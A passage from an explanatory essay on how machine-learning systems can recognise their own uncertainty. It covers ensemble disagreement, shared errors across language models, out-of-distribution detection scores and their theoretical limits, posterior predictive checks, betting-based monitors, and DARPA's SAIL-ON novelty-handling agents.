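Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, trained 24 image classifiers and divided them into equal groups, varying the group size from one to twelve. He averaged the predictions within each group and measured the disagreement between groups on photographs of house numbers, which were unlike anything in the training data. The larger the groups, the less they disagreed, just as averages of large samples vary less than averages of small ones. Members of the same group still disagreed, but the group averages do not show that disagreement.

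Kirsch suggests that a large network may behave like one of these groups, because its layers average over many units. In ensembles trained on handwritten digits, wider networks disagreed less than narrow ones on both familiar and unfamiliar images, with about the same accuracy. He then extracted ten sub-networks from a single wide network and recovered much of the missing disagreement. He acknowledges that this fits his explanation but doesn't prove it. Disagreement did not always become less useful as it shrank. On the digits task, it separated pictures of clothing from digits slightly better in the wider networks. A threshold for flagging unfamiliar inputs that was chosen for a small model could therefore fail on a larger one, even if the larger model still ranks inputs correctly.

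Lower disagreement among models is not a problem if their errors are also getting smaller. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured both disagreement and error in several families of language models. According to their fitted curves, a tenfold increase in model size reduces disagreement by 17% to 37%. The part of the loss that disagreement does not reveal appears to shrink faster, so disagreement accounts for a growing share of the remaining error. How fast that share grows depends on the loss of a perfect forecaster of text, which nobody knows exactly. These measurements are averages over large amounts of text, so a rare input on which every model fails would hardly affect them.

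Training several large language models from scratch takes a lot of computation, and the options that need less lose much of the disagreement between models. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that models that share the first half of their training and then separate lose about 63% of the disagreement that independent models would have. LoRA keeps one trained model fixed and trains a small set of additional weights for each member. This reduced disagreement by a factor of two to four compared with fully retraining each member from the same late starting point.

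### Shared mistakes among different language models

Separately developed models often make the same mistakes, so consulting several may add less safety than expected. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that on multiple-choice questions, the models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. The exam was also easy in one respect, because it always listed the correct answer among the options.

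Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied the use of one model to check another. If two checkers accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the chance that both accept a false claim is

p₁p₂ + ρ √[p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂)].

If two models are each wrong 20% of the time, both are wrong together 4% of the time when their errors are independent, 9.8% when the errors have a correlation of 0.36, and 8.2% when the correlation is 0.26. The two correlations come from an experiment on 15 models from five families, in which simple classifiers judged claims by reading each model's internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the rate of joint mistakes fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of classifier, that rate rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. When choosing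 one model to check another, accuracy can matter more than whether the two come from different families.

Gorbett and colleagues also found a way to expose some shared errors without an answer key. They gave the models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72". If two models each accept both claims, they share an error. But if both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, their answers are consistent and this method can't detect the error.

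### Making the members more different

If these ensembles were too uniform, designers could make the members differ on purpose, for example by adding a penalty for agreement during training. When Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this, disagreement increased at every model size, but mostly because the individual members became worse, and the ensemble's predictions hardly improved.

Combining models with different assumptions is more promising because it enlarges the hypothesis space. Suppose the die agent gets a partner that can learn when the magnet switches on. Whenever the magnet is on, the partner is nearly certain of a six, while the original agent gives it 58%. Their predictions about whether a six is coming then differ by about 0.25 bits, which might prompt someone to look under the table. The partner can help here because its designer thought the order of the rolls might matter, but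 it doesn't help when the die splits.

*Epistemic Artificial Intelligence is Essential for Machine Learning Models* (2025) proposes another way to represent doubt. It argues that a single probability distribution cannot fully express ignorance, and that averaging over models blurs the difference between what a system knows and what it doesn't. It recommends alternatives such as credal sets, which represent belief as a set of distributions, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) develops the same approach. A set that contains both 90/10 and 10/90 preserves a disagreement that the 50/50 average hides. But if a designer builds the set only from the members' predictions, it shrinks to a single distribution whenever they all agree, including when they all classify the leaf as a caddisfly. The designer could widen the set by hand, but every distribution in it would still divide 100% among the 54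 kinds of insect.

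## Detecting inputs unlike the training data

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection tries to recognize inputs that come from a different source than the training data before anyone relies on the system's answer. For example, if five networks all mistake a curled leaf for a caddisfly, comparing their answers won't reveal the error, but comparing the leaf with the training photographs might, because none of the photographs shows a leaf.

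### Scores, thresholds and error rates

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector scores each input, accepts those on one side of a threshold as ordinary, and flags the rest. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, distinguish two kinds of unfamiliar input. In a covariate shift, the labels still apply but the inputs look different, as when a classifier of cats and dogs receives cartoons of them. In a semantic shift, the input belongs to none of the labels. If the same classifier receives a picture of an airplane, for example, every answer it can give is wrong.

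Most detectors reuse a classifier that someone has already trained. A neural classifier turns an input x into a list of features z, which are the numbers in its next-to-last layer. From these it calculates a raw score ℓₖ, or logit, for each label k, and then converts the logits into probabilities:

p(k | x) = exp(ℓₖ) / Σⱼ exp(ℓⱼ)

The simplest OOD score is the maximum softmax probability, maxₖ p(k | x), which is the classifier's confidence in its top label. A low value counts as strange. The energy score uses the logits before the conversion:

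E(x) = −log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ)

A high energy marks an input as unlike the training data. Energy and the top label's probability can rank inputs differently because converting logits to probabilities discards their overall level. Logits of 10, 2 and 1 give the top label a probability of 99.95%, and so do logits of 2, −6 and −7, but the energy is about −10 for the first set and −2 for the second. Some detectors use the largest logit instead, which also keeps this information.

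Mahalanobis distance ignores the logits and measures how far the features lie from those of the nearest class:

M(x) = minₖ (z − μₖ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (z − μₖ)

Here μₖ is the average feature list for class k, and V is the covariance matrix, which records how much the features vary within a class and how they vary together. Multiplying by the inverse of V scales distance by this variation. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, a gap of 5 adds 25 to the score in the first but only 0.25 in the second.

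The fourth approach uses a generative model instead of a classifier. The model learns the probability density p(x) of the training inputs, and the detector flags new inputs to which the model assigns a low density.

Researchers usually compare detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random OOD input as stranger than a random ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but anyone who uses a detector has to choose one. A second measure is therefore the share of OOD inputs a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs. Suppose a detector accepts 60% of OOD inputs at that threshold, and 1% of all inputs are OOD. Out of 10,000 inputs, it flags 40 of the 100 OOD inputs and 495 of the 9,900 ordinary ones, so more than 90% of its alarms are false.

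### How features and confidence mislead

Li and colleagues argue that the scores taken from classifiers don't measure whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data. Mahalanobis distance measures how unusual the input's features are, and the logit scores measure how unsure the classifier is about which label to choose.

To test the first kind, they trained a small network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features almost entirely overlapped with the cats' because training hadn't required the network to distinguish the two. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

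A network trained on only three classes probably learns little about animals, so Li and colleagues also examined networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained a linear classifier on labelled features from both ordinary and OOD photographs, although a real detector would not have those labels. On the harder collections, even this "oracle" could not fully separate the two. They call the remaining error irreducible, which is slightly too strong because a nonlinear classifier might do better with the same features, but the error is a reasonable estimate of what the features lack.

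Much of the other error came from features that were irrelevant to distinguishing OOD inputs from the training data. Keeping only the directions in feature space that best separated a given OOD collection raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the best directions depended on the collection. For one network, the directions that helped most with photographs of unfamiliar objects made the detector worse at recognizing textures and wildlife. A designer therefore can't choose the best directions in advance without knowing what the OOD inputs will be.

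The logit scores mix uncertainty about which label is right with uncertainty about whether any label is. Many ImageNet photographs show several things with their own labels, such as a desk with a keyboard and a coffee mug. A good classifier should be unsure which label to give them, although they are ordinary inputs. When Li and colleagues used the scores to separate such photographs from OOD ones, the AUROC was only about 0.6. The opposite error occurred with pictures of striped textures, which belong to none of the 1,000 classes. The networks were as confident about these as about ordinary photographs, and detection was no better than chance.

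The maximum softmax probability let through 66.5% of OOD photographs on average across 14 networks and three OOD collections, with thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary photographs. The other logit scores, including energy, let through more than 60%. These averages include some old and small networks, but the largest network still let through 45% to 56% of the unfamiliar objects, depending on the score.

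### Attempts at repair

If a classifier is too confident about strange inputs, its designers can train it not to be. Outlier exposure adds a second collection of images that belong to none of the classes, and trains the network to spread its probability evenly over the labels whenever it sees one:

total loss = loss on ordinary data + α × loss on outliers, measured against equal probabilities

The constant α sets how much weight the outliers get. Li and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The network became better at detecting most kinds of new object, but not handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs in the outlier set. It also made more errors on ordinary images. Its accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced pictures of the ten known classes, because training it to have low confidence on a wide range of images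 also lowered its confidence on some it should have recognized.

Suitable outliers can also be hard to find. *AP-OOD* (2026) gives the example of detecting defective factory machines by their sound. Recordings of healthy machines are plentiful, but defects are too rare to provide a varied collection.

Another fix gives the classifier an extra label for everything else, like the "garbage" class mentioned earlier. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra "unseen" class. The network correctly put bottles and cans into that class, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to keyboards and porcupines. The extra class works when the designer can collect examples similar to the strange inputs that will turn up later. That is difficult for a self-driving car, which will certainly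 meet strange things, but different ones each time.

Epistemic uncertainty often rises for OOD inputs, as researchers had hoped, but it also shrinks as ordinary data accumulate. With unlimited data, a Bayesian network would have no uncertainty about its weights, so its epistemic uncertainty would be zero for every input, including a picture of something it had never been shown. Li and colleagues used Bayesian inference to fit the last layer of a network that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, OOD detection got worse, approaching that of a single network with fixed weights. More photographs of these three classes reduce uncertainty about how to recognize them, but provide no evidence that other classes don't exist.

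The remaining hope is to train larger networks on more varied data, because they learn more features, and some of these will distinguish things the classifier's labels don't require it to distinguish. The largest network that Li and colleagues tested was a version of DINOv2, a vision model trained on an internet-scale collection of unlabelled images. On unfamiliar objects, the oracle's error was still over 5%, and the best practical score did much worse than the oracle. The oracle's error fell only slowly as networks grew.

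### Why low density is not evidence of another source

Density seems to avoid these problems because it concerns the inputs and not the labels. But a detector needs the probability that an input came from a different source, and Bayes' rule gives this as

P(OOD | x) = π q(x) / [π q(x) + (1 − π) p(x)]

Here p(x) is the density of ordinary inputs, q(x) is the density of OOD inputs, and π is the share of inputs that are OOD. A generative model supplies only p(x). The probability that x is OOD also depends on the ratio q(x)/p(x), and nobody knows q because it describes inputs nobody has foreseen. The likelihood of the data under a catch-all hypothesis is unknown for the same reason.

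Li and colleagues illustrate this with numbers drawn from two bell curves of standard deviation 1. Ordinary inputs are centred on 0, written N(0,1), and OOD inputs on 2, written N(2,1). The inputs 3 and −3 have the same low density under the ordinary curve, so a density-based method gives them the same score. But 3 is about 55 times as probable under the OOD curve as under the ordinary one, while −3 is about 3,000 times less probable, so −3 is almost certainly a rare ordinary input.

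In this example, a worse model of the ordinary data makes a better detector. If the model is exactly right and centres its curve on 0, the AUROC is 0.86. Moving the curve's centre far to the left makes the model describe the data very badly, but its density then falls steadily as x increases, so it ranks larger numbers as stranger. This ranking is the best possible only because the OOD inputs lie to the right, and it raises the AUROC to 0.92. If the OOD inputs were centred on −2, the correct model would still score 0.86 and the shifted one 0.08. An accurate density is a sensible choice when the location of the OOD inputs is unknown, but it does not reveal that location.

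The same conflict appears with real data. Li and colleagues fitted bell curves to the ImageNet features of a standard network, then deliberately made the fit worse by ignoring more and more of the measured covariance. Each step improved detection of unfamiliar objects. They also tested a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators, using its training loss as the score. This failed badly at detecting textures but did reasonably well on wildlife.

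Density also depends on how finely a model divides the world. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common in the training data, but there are 10 breeds of cat and 1,000 breeds of dog, with each breed equally common within its species. A model that tracks breeds gives each cat breed a probability of 5% and each dog breed 0.05%. It therefore rates every dog as a hundred times less probable than any cat, which doesn't help detect animals missing from the training data, such as horses.

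Some researchers instead measure typicality, which is whether an input belongs to a region where most of the data lie. In a bell curve with 10,000 independent dimensions, each with a standard deviation of 1, the density is highest at the centre, but nearly every point lies at a distance of about 100 from it. A point at the centre is therefore very untypical when judged by distance. But Li and colleagues observe that the centre looks typical when judged by the average of a point's coordinates, which is close to zero for nearly all the data. Researchers therefore have to choose which property to measure, and that choice again depends on the strange inputs they expect.

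### What ordinary data can teach a detector

The arguments so far concern particular scores, but Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, ask whether any algorithm could learn to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. The algorithm receives only ordinary data and must return a rule that either rejects an input or accepts and labels it. The paper considers a family of situations, each with its own ordinary and OOD distributions. Detection is learnable for that family if, in every situation, a single algorithm's expected error approaches the lowest error possible with the rules available to it as the amount of ordinary data grows.

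Their first impossibility theorem is that detection is not learnable if the family includes every situation. The obstacle is overlap between OOD and ordinary inputs. In the extreme case, the two look exactly alike. The best rule is then to accept everything if 10% of inputs are OOD, which gives an error of 10%, and to reject everything if 90% are. The ordinary data are identical in both cases, so the learner has no way to determine which rule to choose.

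A second theorem shows that detection can be unlearnable even when the two kinds of input never overlap. This happens when the learner's rules have a finite VC dimension, can accept infinitely many inputs, and can reject any given input. The VC dimension is the largest number of points that the rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees success in learning from labelled examples, but it doesn't here because all the examples come from one of the two kinds.

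For fully connected neural networks, Fang and colleagues show that when ordinary and OOD data do not overlap, detection is learnable only if the set of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible colour images of just 32 by 32 pixels, so a guarantee that depends on finiteness has little practical value. A more useful result covers ordinary data that can come from only finitely many distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when each distribution has a single rule that is nearly the best both at handling its data and at rejecting every OOD source that might accompany it. This can hold when the OOD images differ clearly from the ordinary ones in content and style. The extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar impossibility theorems for AUROC and concludes that nobody should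 expect one detector to work everywhere.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, find that detection is easier than the theory implied in some respects and harder in another. They prove that a learner may be unable to learn to detect strange inputs even if those inputs never overlap with ordinary ones and the learner can use any rule, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Their proof uses rules that accept every number between 0 and 1 except one, and the strange inputs all equal that number. However many ordinary numbers the learner has seen, infinitely many unseen ones remain, and any of them could be the exception. If the learner accepts unseen numbers, it may accept the strange one, and if it rejects them, it rejects nearly all future ordinary inputs.

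They then look for assumptions that make detection possible. They also relax the definition of success from uniform to non-uniform learning. In uniform learning, one amount of data, known in advance, is enough for every situation in the family. In non-uniform learning, the learner still reaches the required accuracy, but the amount of data it needs depends on the situation.

| What the learner may assume | Non-uniform learning | Uniform learning |
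|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and OOD inputs do not overlap | Impossible | Impossible |
| A gap of known width separates them | Possible | Possible if the ordinary region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and the density of one of them changes only gradually | Possible | Possible if the ordinary region has a known maximum size |
| They do not overlap, and the ordinary region is convex (without dents or holes) | Impossible in two or more dimensions | Impossible in two or more dimensions |
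| As in the row above, and ordinary inputs have a density | Possible | Impossible in two or more dimensions |

For the second row, where OOD inputs are always more than a distance τ from ordinary ones, the learner can draw a ball of radius τ around each training example and accept any input inside a ball. It will never accept an OOD input, and as the examples accumulate, the balls cover more of the ordinary region. If the ordinary region is convex, the learner accepts everything that lies between its training examples.

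Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that real detectors may succeed because real data happen to have such properties. That is plausible, but ordinary data alone cannot confirm it, because the width of the gap depends on the OOD inputs as well as the ordinary ones. A learner that assumes too wide a gap will accept OOD inputs with no sign of error. The theorems therefore still depend on an assumption about where OOD inputs begin, though it is weaker than assuming that nothing lies outside the model.

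### How well detectors work in practice

Detectors do much better than chance on many benchmarks. In a talk reviewing experiments on image classifiers, Dietterich reports a test on CIFAR-100, a collection of tiny photographs, with 80 known classes and 20 new ones. Two general-purpose outlier detectors applied to the network's features had AUROCs of 0.51 and 0.44, no better than guessing (0.5). The largest logit had an AUROC of 0.72. Over a wider set of experiments, its AUROC ranged from 0.73 to 0.91, and training the classifier carefully improved it.

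The difference arises because new objects often aren't outliers in feature space. Training pulls the known classes outward from the centre, each in its own direction, while most images of new classes stay near the middle. Dietterich's explanation, the "familiarity hypothesis", is that the network detects a new object only by the absence of familiar features. To test this, his group blurred the objects in photographs and measured which features changed. Most of the logit came from features that respond to the presence of something on the object, as the hypothesis predicts. A classifier trained on horses but not elephants would flag an elephant because its head activates few known features, not because it has a trunk. A classifier trained on elephants would accept one with wings, since all the familiar parts are there, but might flag an ordinary elephant standing behind a tree because some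 of those parts are hidden.

Better features should therefore help, and several recent results support this. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026), in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*, took features from large models pretrained on broad data, without fine-tuning them. They fitted two detectors to these features. The first uses a single Mahalanobis distance for all the ordinary data, without class labels, and the second uses a small diffusion model to learn the local shape of the feature distribution. Across 59 combinations of model and task, covering images and text, both detectors generally improved with the quality of the features, and with the strongest models they performed about equally well. With CIFAR-100 as ordinary data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, a difficult pair because the photographs are so similar,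 the second detector reached an AUROC of 0.943. It adds only about 5 milliseconds, so it can check a prompt before a language model starts to answer.

These results are a serious reply to the example of the dogs, but the strange inputs were strange only relative to the task. A model with broad training has very probably been shown many cats and ships, so it has features for them, and the detector only has to separate them from the 100 ordinary classes. Li and colleagues found evidence of this effect. Networks were much better at detecting the "unfamiliar" objects if their earlier training had included the larger collection those objects came from, while their accuracy on ordinary photographs hardly changed. In terms of Dietterich's nested regions, broad training helps detect inputs that lie between the task and the edge of the modelled region, but it gives less reason for confidence about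 inputs beyond that edge. Adapting the model to a task can also undo some of the benefit. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that simple further training on ordinary data made DINOv2 a worse detector.

Detection is hardest when strange inputs share the style of ordinary ones. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) tested eight single-domain datasets. With the threshold again set to accept 95% of ordinary inputs, a detector built on a separate "teacher" network accepted 1.09% of inputs from other domains but 81.21% of inputs from unseen classes in the same domain. The paper describes detecting unseen classes within a domain as largely unsolved. The leaf among the insects is somewhere between the two cases, since it is not an insect but comes from the same stream and the same camera.

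Some of the progress on benchmarks is also an artefact of how researchers measure it. Many detectors use a few OOD examples to set constants or train a final layer, and researchers usually test them on other examples from the same OOD collection. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tested detectors on collections not used for fitting. The table gives some of their average AUROCs, with the usual test before the slash and the stricter one after it.

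| What the detector fits to OOD examples | ImageNet | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.891 / 0.891 | 0.808 / 0.808 |
| Weights for 13 summary measures | 0.921 / 0.902 | 0.852 / 0.804 |
| Weights for all the features | 0.989 / 0.917 | 0.945 / 0.747 |

The most flexible detector appeared nearly perfect on ImageNet, but about three quarters of its gain over the unfitted detector disappeared with a new collection. On CIFAR-100, it ended up worse than the detector that had used no OOD examples. It had mainly learned to recognize particular collections. Lee and Kang found no such problem when researchers adjusted only one constant on a separate validation collection. The AUROC of 0.81 to 0.89 in the first row is also encouraging, because it is well above chance and required no OOD examples.

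Benchmarks can also make a detector look worse than it is. Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, traced an AUROC of 0.326 on scanned documents to a mistake in the test. Memos, the class meant to be unknown, were in the training data, so the detector correctly scored them as familiar. After memos were removed from the training data, the same detector scored 0.911. In 19 corrected tests, a classifier trained on labelled examples of both ordinary and unfamiliar inputs separated them with an AUROC of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector fitted to ordinary data alone matched it. Li and colleagues found the same gap between their oracle and practical scores. The network often contains the information needed to recognise an unfamiliar input, but a detector needs examples of such inputs to locate that information.

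### Familiar inputs under a changed rule

Even a perfect OOD detector would not detect every wrong model. The joint distribution of inputs x and outcomes y has two parts:

p(x, y) = p(x) × p(y | x)

The first part describes which inputs occur, and the second is the rule that connects them with outcomes. An OOD score depends only on the input, so if the rule changes while the inputs stay the same, the scores stay the same, however good the detector is.

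Dietterich's examples of novelty include a car that loses its power steering. Turning the wheel no longer has its usual effect, but the road looks the same, so a detector that examines the camera images has nothing to flag. Robot controllers may also fail without warning. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) proposes tracking a robot's progress on its task, as judged from the controller's internal activity, instead of relying only on how unusual its surroundings look.

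A model can also be right about an input unlike its training data. A blurred photograph of a cat may differ from everything in the training data and still be easy to classify. Li and colleagues report that a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another failed to flag at least 95% of sentence pairs from a collection of image captions. They count this as a detection failure, but the model's three labels (the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither) also apply to captions, so the model may have labeled many of the unflagged pairs correctly. Li and colleagues recommend deciding first whether a system should flag a change or cope with it.

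For the die agent, a detector that examines photographs of the table could flag the die that split in two, because the halves look unlike anything in the earlier photographs. It would miss a swap for a die that looks the same. It would also miss the magnet under the table, which changes only how often the photographs show a six.

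## Noticing that a model's predictions keep failing

To detect the magnet, someone has to compare the agent's forecasts with the faces that come up. Bayes' rule has no step for this, so a person or a second program outside the model has to test whether any of the agent's hypotheses fits the record.

### Comparing the record with simulated ones

A posterior predictive check uses the fitted model to generate imaginary records and looks for ways in which the real one differs from them:

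1. Draw a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its posterior probability.
2. Simulate a record as long as the real one under that hypothesis.
3. Calculate some summary of the simulated record, called the test statistic.
4. Repeat many times, and find the share of simulated records whose statistic is at least as extreme as the real one's.

If the share is tiny, the real record would be a freak event under the model.

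Suppose the magnet has been acting for 1,000 rolls, of which 583 showed a six. If the statistic is the number of sixes, the model passes easily, because the agent took its estimate of 58% from that number. A better statistic is the number of consecutive pairs of rolls without a six. Under the agent's model, a pair has no six with probability (5/12)², or about 17%, so about 173 of the 999 pairs should have none. The real record has no such pairs, because the magnet forces a six on every second roll.

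The swapped die is harder to detect. The total number of sixes in all 21,000 rolls again matches the agent's estimate. For the last thousand rolls, the agent's model predicts about 197 sixes with a standard deviation of 13, but a fair die typically gives 167. This shortfall of 2.4 standard deviations is suspicious but not conclusive.

The statistician George Box argued in 1980 that scientific modelling alternates between estimation, which takes the model for granted, and criticism of the model. Gelman and Shalizi likewise place predictive checks outside Bayesian updating. A failed check gives the statistician a reason to build a better model, but it doesn't move probability to a rival hypothesis, so nobody has to write one down in advance. Still, whoever thought of counting pairs of rolls without a six must have had some idea that the order of the rolls might matter. With enough data, checks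 can also detect trivial flaws in a model, so someone has to judge whether a flaw affects the task.

### When the true model may not be on the list

In their 1994 textbook *Bayesian Theory*, José Bernardo and Adrian Smith call a setting "M-closed" if the true model is among those being compared and "M-open" if it is not. A statistician can sensibly ask how probable each model is in an M-closed setting, but can only ask how well each one predicts in an M-open setting, where every model on the list is false.

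The two questions can have very different answers. In the earlier coin example, 5,050 heads in 10,000 tosses made the agent practically certain that the chance of heads was 3/4. Stacking, a method for M-open settings, chooses the weights that make the combined forecast score best on data held out from fitting. Here it gives 51% of the weight to 3/4 and 49% to 1/4, so the forecast chance of heads is 0.505. These weights are not degrees of belief. Stacking assumes that future data will resemble past data, so it would not help with a swapped die.

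### Betting against a model

A predictive check usually happens once, after the data are in. A system in use needs a test that can run all the time, and betting provides one. Suppose a model gives heads a probability of 1/2, and a monitor starts with one unit of money and stakes all of it on every toss, at the model's odds, as if heads had a probability of 3/4. Each result multiplies the money by the monitor's probability for it divided by the model's:

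- heads: (3/4) / (1/2) = 1.5
- tails: (1/4) / (1/2) = 0.5

Eight heads in a row turn one unit into 1.5⁸, or about 25.6.

If the model is right, the game is fair, because the average multiplier is (1.5 + 0.5)/2 = 1. Suppose the monitor decides to stop as soon as it has 20 units. Its expected money is still at most one unit, so its chance of ever getting there can be at most one in twenty. This is a case of Ville's inequality, which the French mathematician Jean Ville published in 1939:

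P(the money ever reaches c times the starting amount) ≤ 1/c

If the alarm is set at 20 units, the chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5%, however long the monitor runs. Ordinary significance tests don't have this property. Someone who repeats a 5% test after every toss of a fair coin is certain to get a false alarm eventually.

### The alternative hypothesis inside the bet

The false-alarm guarantee doesn't depend on any alternative hypothesis, because if the model is correct, the monitor will rarely make much money, however it bets. An alarm means only that the fair-coin model is predicting badly, not that the probability of heads is 3/4. The monitor's money is therefore a reasonable candidate for a state that represents "the truth is outside my model".

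The monitor can miss a wrong model. After any number of tosses, its money equals the likelihood of the record under a 3/4 chance of heads divided by the record's likelihood under a fair coin. The bet is in effect an alternative hypothesis, and the monitor gains only if that hypothesis predicts better than the model does. If the coin lands heads 60% of the time, the model is wrong but the monitor still tends to lose money, because this bet pays in the long run only when the chance of heads is above about 63%. If the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, each pair of tosses multiplies the money by 0.75, leaving 6% of it after 20 tosses. A monitor that bet on each toss differing from the last would have raised the alarm by the ninth toss.

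A monitor can spread its money over several bets. If it puts a third each on heads, on tails and on alternation, it can detect all three patterns, but it needs eleven heads in a row, instead of eight, to reach 20 units. Putnam's argument applies again if the monitor spreads its money over every computable pattern, as Solomonoff's mixture does. For any betting program, there is a computable sequence on which a monitor running that program never has more money than it started with, even though a fair coin is a completely wrong model of the sequence.

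Even a monitor that bets with the true probabilities may take a long time to reach 20 units. The base-2 logarithm of its money grows on average by the relative entropy between the truth and the model's forecast, and going from 1 unit to 20 takes 4.3 bits. A monitor that knew the magnet's rule and bet on whether each roll showed a six would gain about 0.65 bits per roll, so it would need about seven rolls. One that bet with a fair die's probabilities after the swap would gain 0.004 bits per roll and need about a thousand rolls.

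### Novelties hidden from the designers

Researchers who test their own system's response to surprises usually know what the surprises will be. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) tried to avoid this in its SAIL-ON programme (2019–2023). *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physics puzzles that came out of the programme, reports that SAIL-ON defined a novelty as a situation that violates the stated or unstated assumptions in an agent's model of the outside world.

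*Introduction to open-world AI* (Holder, Langley and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which ten teams built agents and six other teams built the tests. A "firewall" between the two groups kept the agents' designers from learning which novelties to expect. The domains included Monopoly, Minecraft, Angry Birds and image recognition. By the end, each agent had to handle eight types of novelty in three domains, plus a military one. In chess, for example, the rooks and bishops might swap starting positions, or captured pieces might return to the board after a delay.

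Each trial began with ordinary games, and at some point the evaluators introduced a novelty that persisted to the end. They counted a detection as correct only if the agent first reported a novelty after that point. They also recorded the share of trials with a false alarm and how many games the agent took to notice the change. To measure recovery, they divided the agent's performance after the novelty by a standard agent's performance before it. A score of 1 means the agent played the changed game as well as the standard agent played the original.

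*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues, 2021) reports an early evaluation on Monopoly. The agent won 76% of its games before any novelty was introduced. Each cell in the table gives the results for easy, medium and hard novelties.

| Kind of novelty | Trials with correct detection | Games won afterwards |
|---|---|---|
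| New classes of object or action | 40% / 47% / 48% | 71% / 65% / 29% |
| Changed attributes, such as rents | 90% / 90% / 75% | 70% / 94% / 62% |
| Changed layout, such as the order of properties | 52% / 32% / 32% | 75% / 78% / 82% |

How well the agent detected changes had little to do with how well it recovered from them. It detected only a third of the hard layout changes but won more games than before. It detected nearly half of the hard new classes but then lost most of its games, doing worse than the best rival team, which won 43%. This mismatch probably arose largely because the agent read many values, such as current rents, directly from the game at each step, so it could adapt to some changes without identifying them. Holder and colleagues similarly conclude from the whole programme that performance after a novelty does not depend directly on detecting it accurately. Some agents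 coped because their method never relied on the detail that changed.

A later Monopoly agent did much better. *Methods and Mechanisms for Interactive Novelty Handling in Adversarial Environments* (Thai, Shen and colleagues, 2023) describes an outside evaluation with more than 60 hidden novelties and at least 600 tournaments of 100 games. The agent raised no false alarms and detected the novelty in every trial except those with hard changes to the relations between properties, where it detected 80%. Averaged over the nine categories, it won about 89% of its games before the novelty and 88% after. The two evaluations classified novelties differently, so their scores aren't strictly comparable.

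The agent missed 20% of the hard relation changes. One kind of rule change, for instance, affected only a player who owned all the green properties, which are so expensive that the agent might never buy them all. A monitor can't detect a failed prediction if the agent's choices keep it from ever making that prediction.

Failed predictions are also easy to notice in Monopoly because, apart from the dice and cards, its rules determine exactly what follows from each move. A single wrong bank balance is therefore strong evidence that something has changed. In a noisier setting, an alarm triggered by every surprise would go off constantly. The agent in *Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Adapting to Open World Novelty* (2023) stops learning once it has mastered a task, and resumes when observations contradict the same rule twice in a row or when the same situation repeatedly leads to failed predictions.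 Requiring more failures would reduce false alarms but delay the response.

### From a failed prediction to a revised model

*Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents* (Langley, 2019) separates monitoring, which detects an anomaly, from diagnosis, which looks for its cause, and repair, which changes the model. Its example is an underwater vehicle that keeps veering to the right. The cause could be a cross current or a misaligned propeller, which would lead to the same failed prediction but need different repairs.

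Thai and colleagues show how a program can do this with explicit rules. In their example, a player with 500 dollars pays to leave jail. The known fine is 50, so the agent predicts a balance of 450, but the game shows 477. The program then:

1. deletes the rule that the fine is 50;
2. tries every whole number from 1 to 500 in its place;
3. works out the balance that each would produce;
4. discards every value that contradicts the observed balance.

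The only remaining possibility is a fine of 23, so the agent adopts that rule and uses it to plan its next moves. In the team's own tests, this kind of revision raised the agent's win rate by 7 to 17 percentage points, depending on the type of novelty.

Deleting the old rule lets the agent consider possibilities it had excluded, but they all come from a list that the designers wrote. Suppose the fine was still 50 and a new rule gave players a rebate of 27 on leaving jail. The agent would again conclude that the fine was 23. Its predictions might then be correct until a player received the rebate without paying the fine.

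Other agents search more widely. *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds* (Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2023) describes HYDRA, which looks for changes to its planning model that would make its predictions match its observations again. Holder and colleagues describe Coltrane, which writes small changes to the program it uses as its model of the game.

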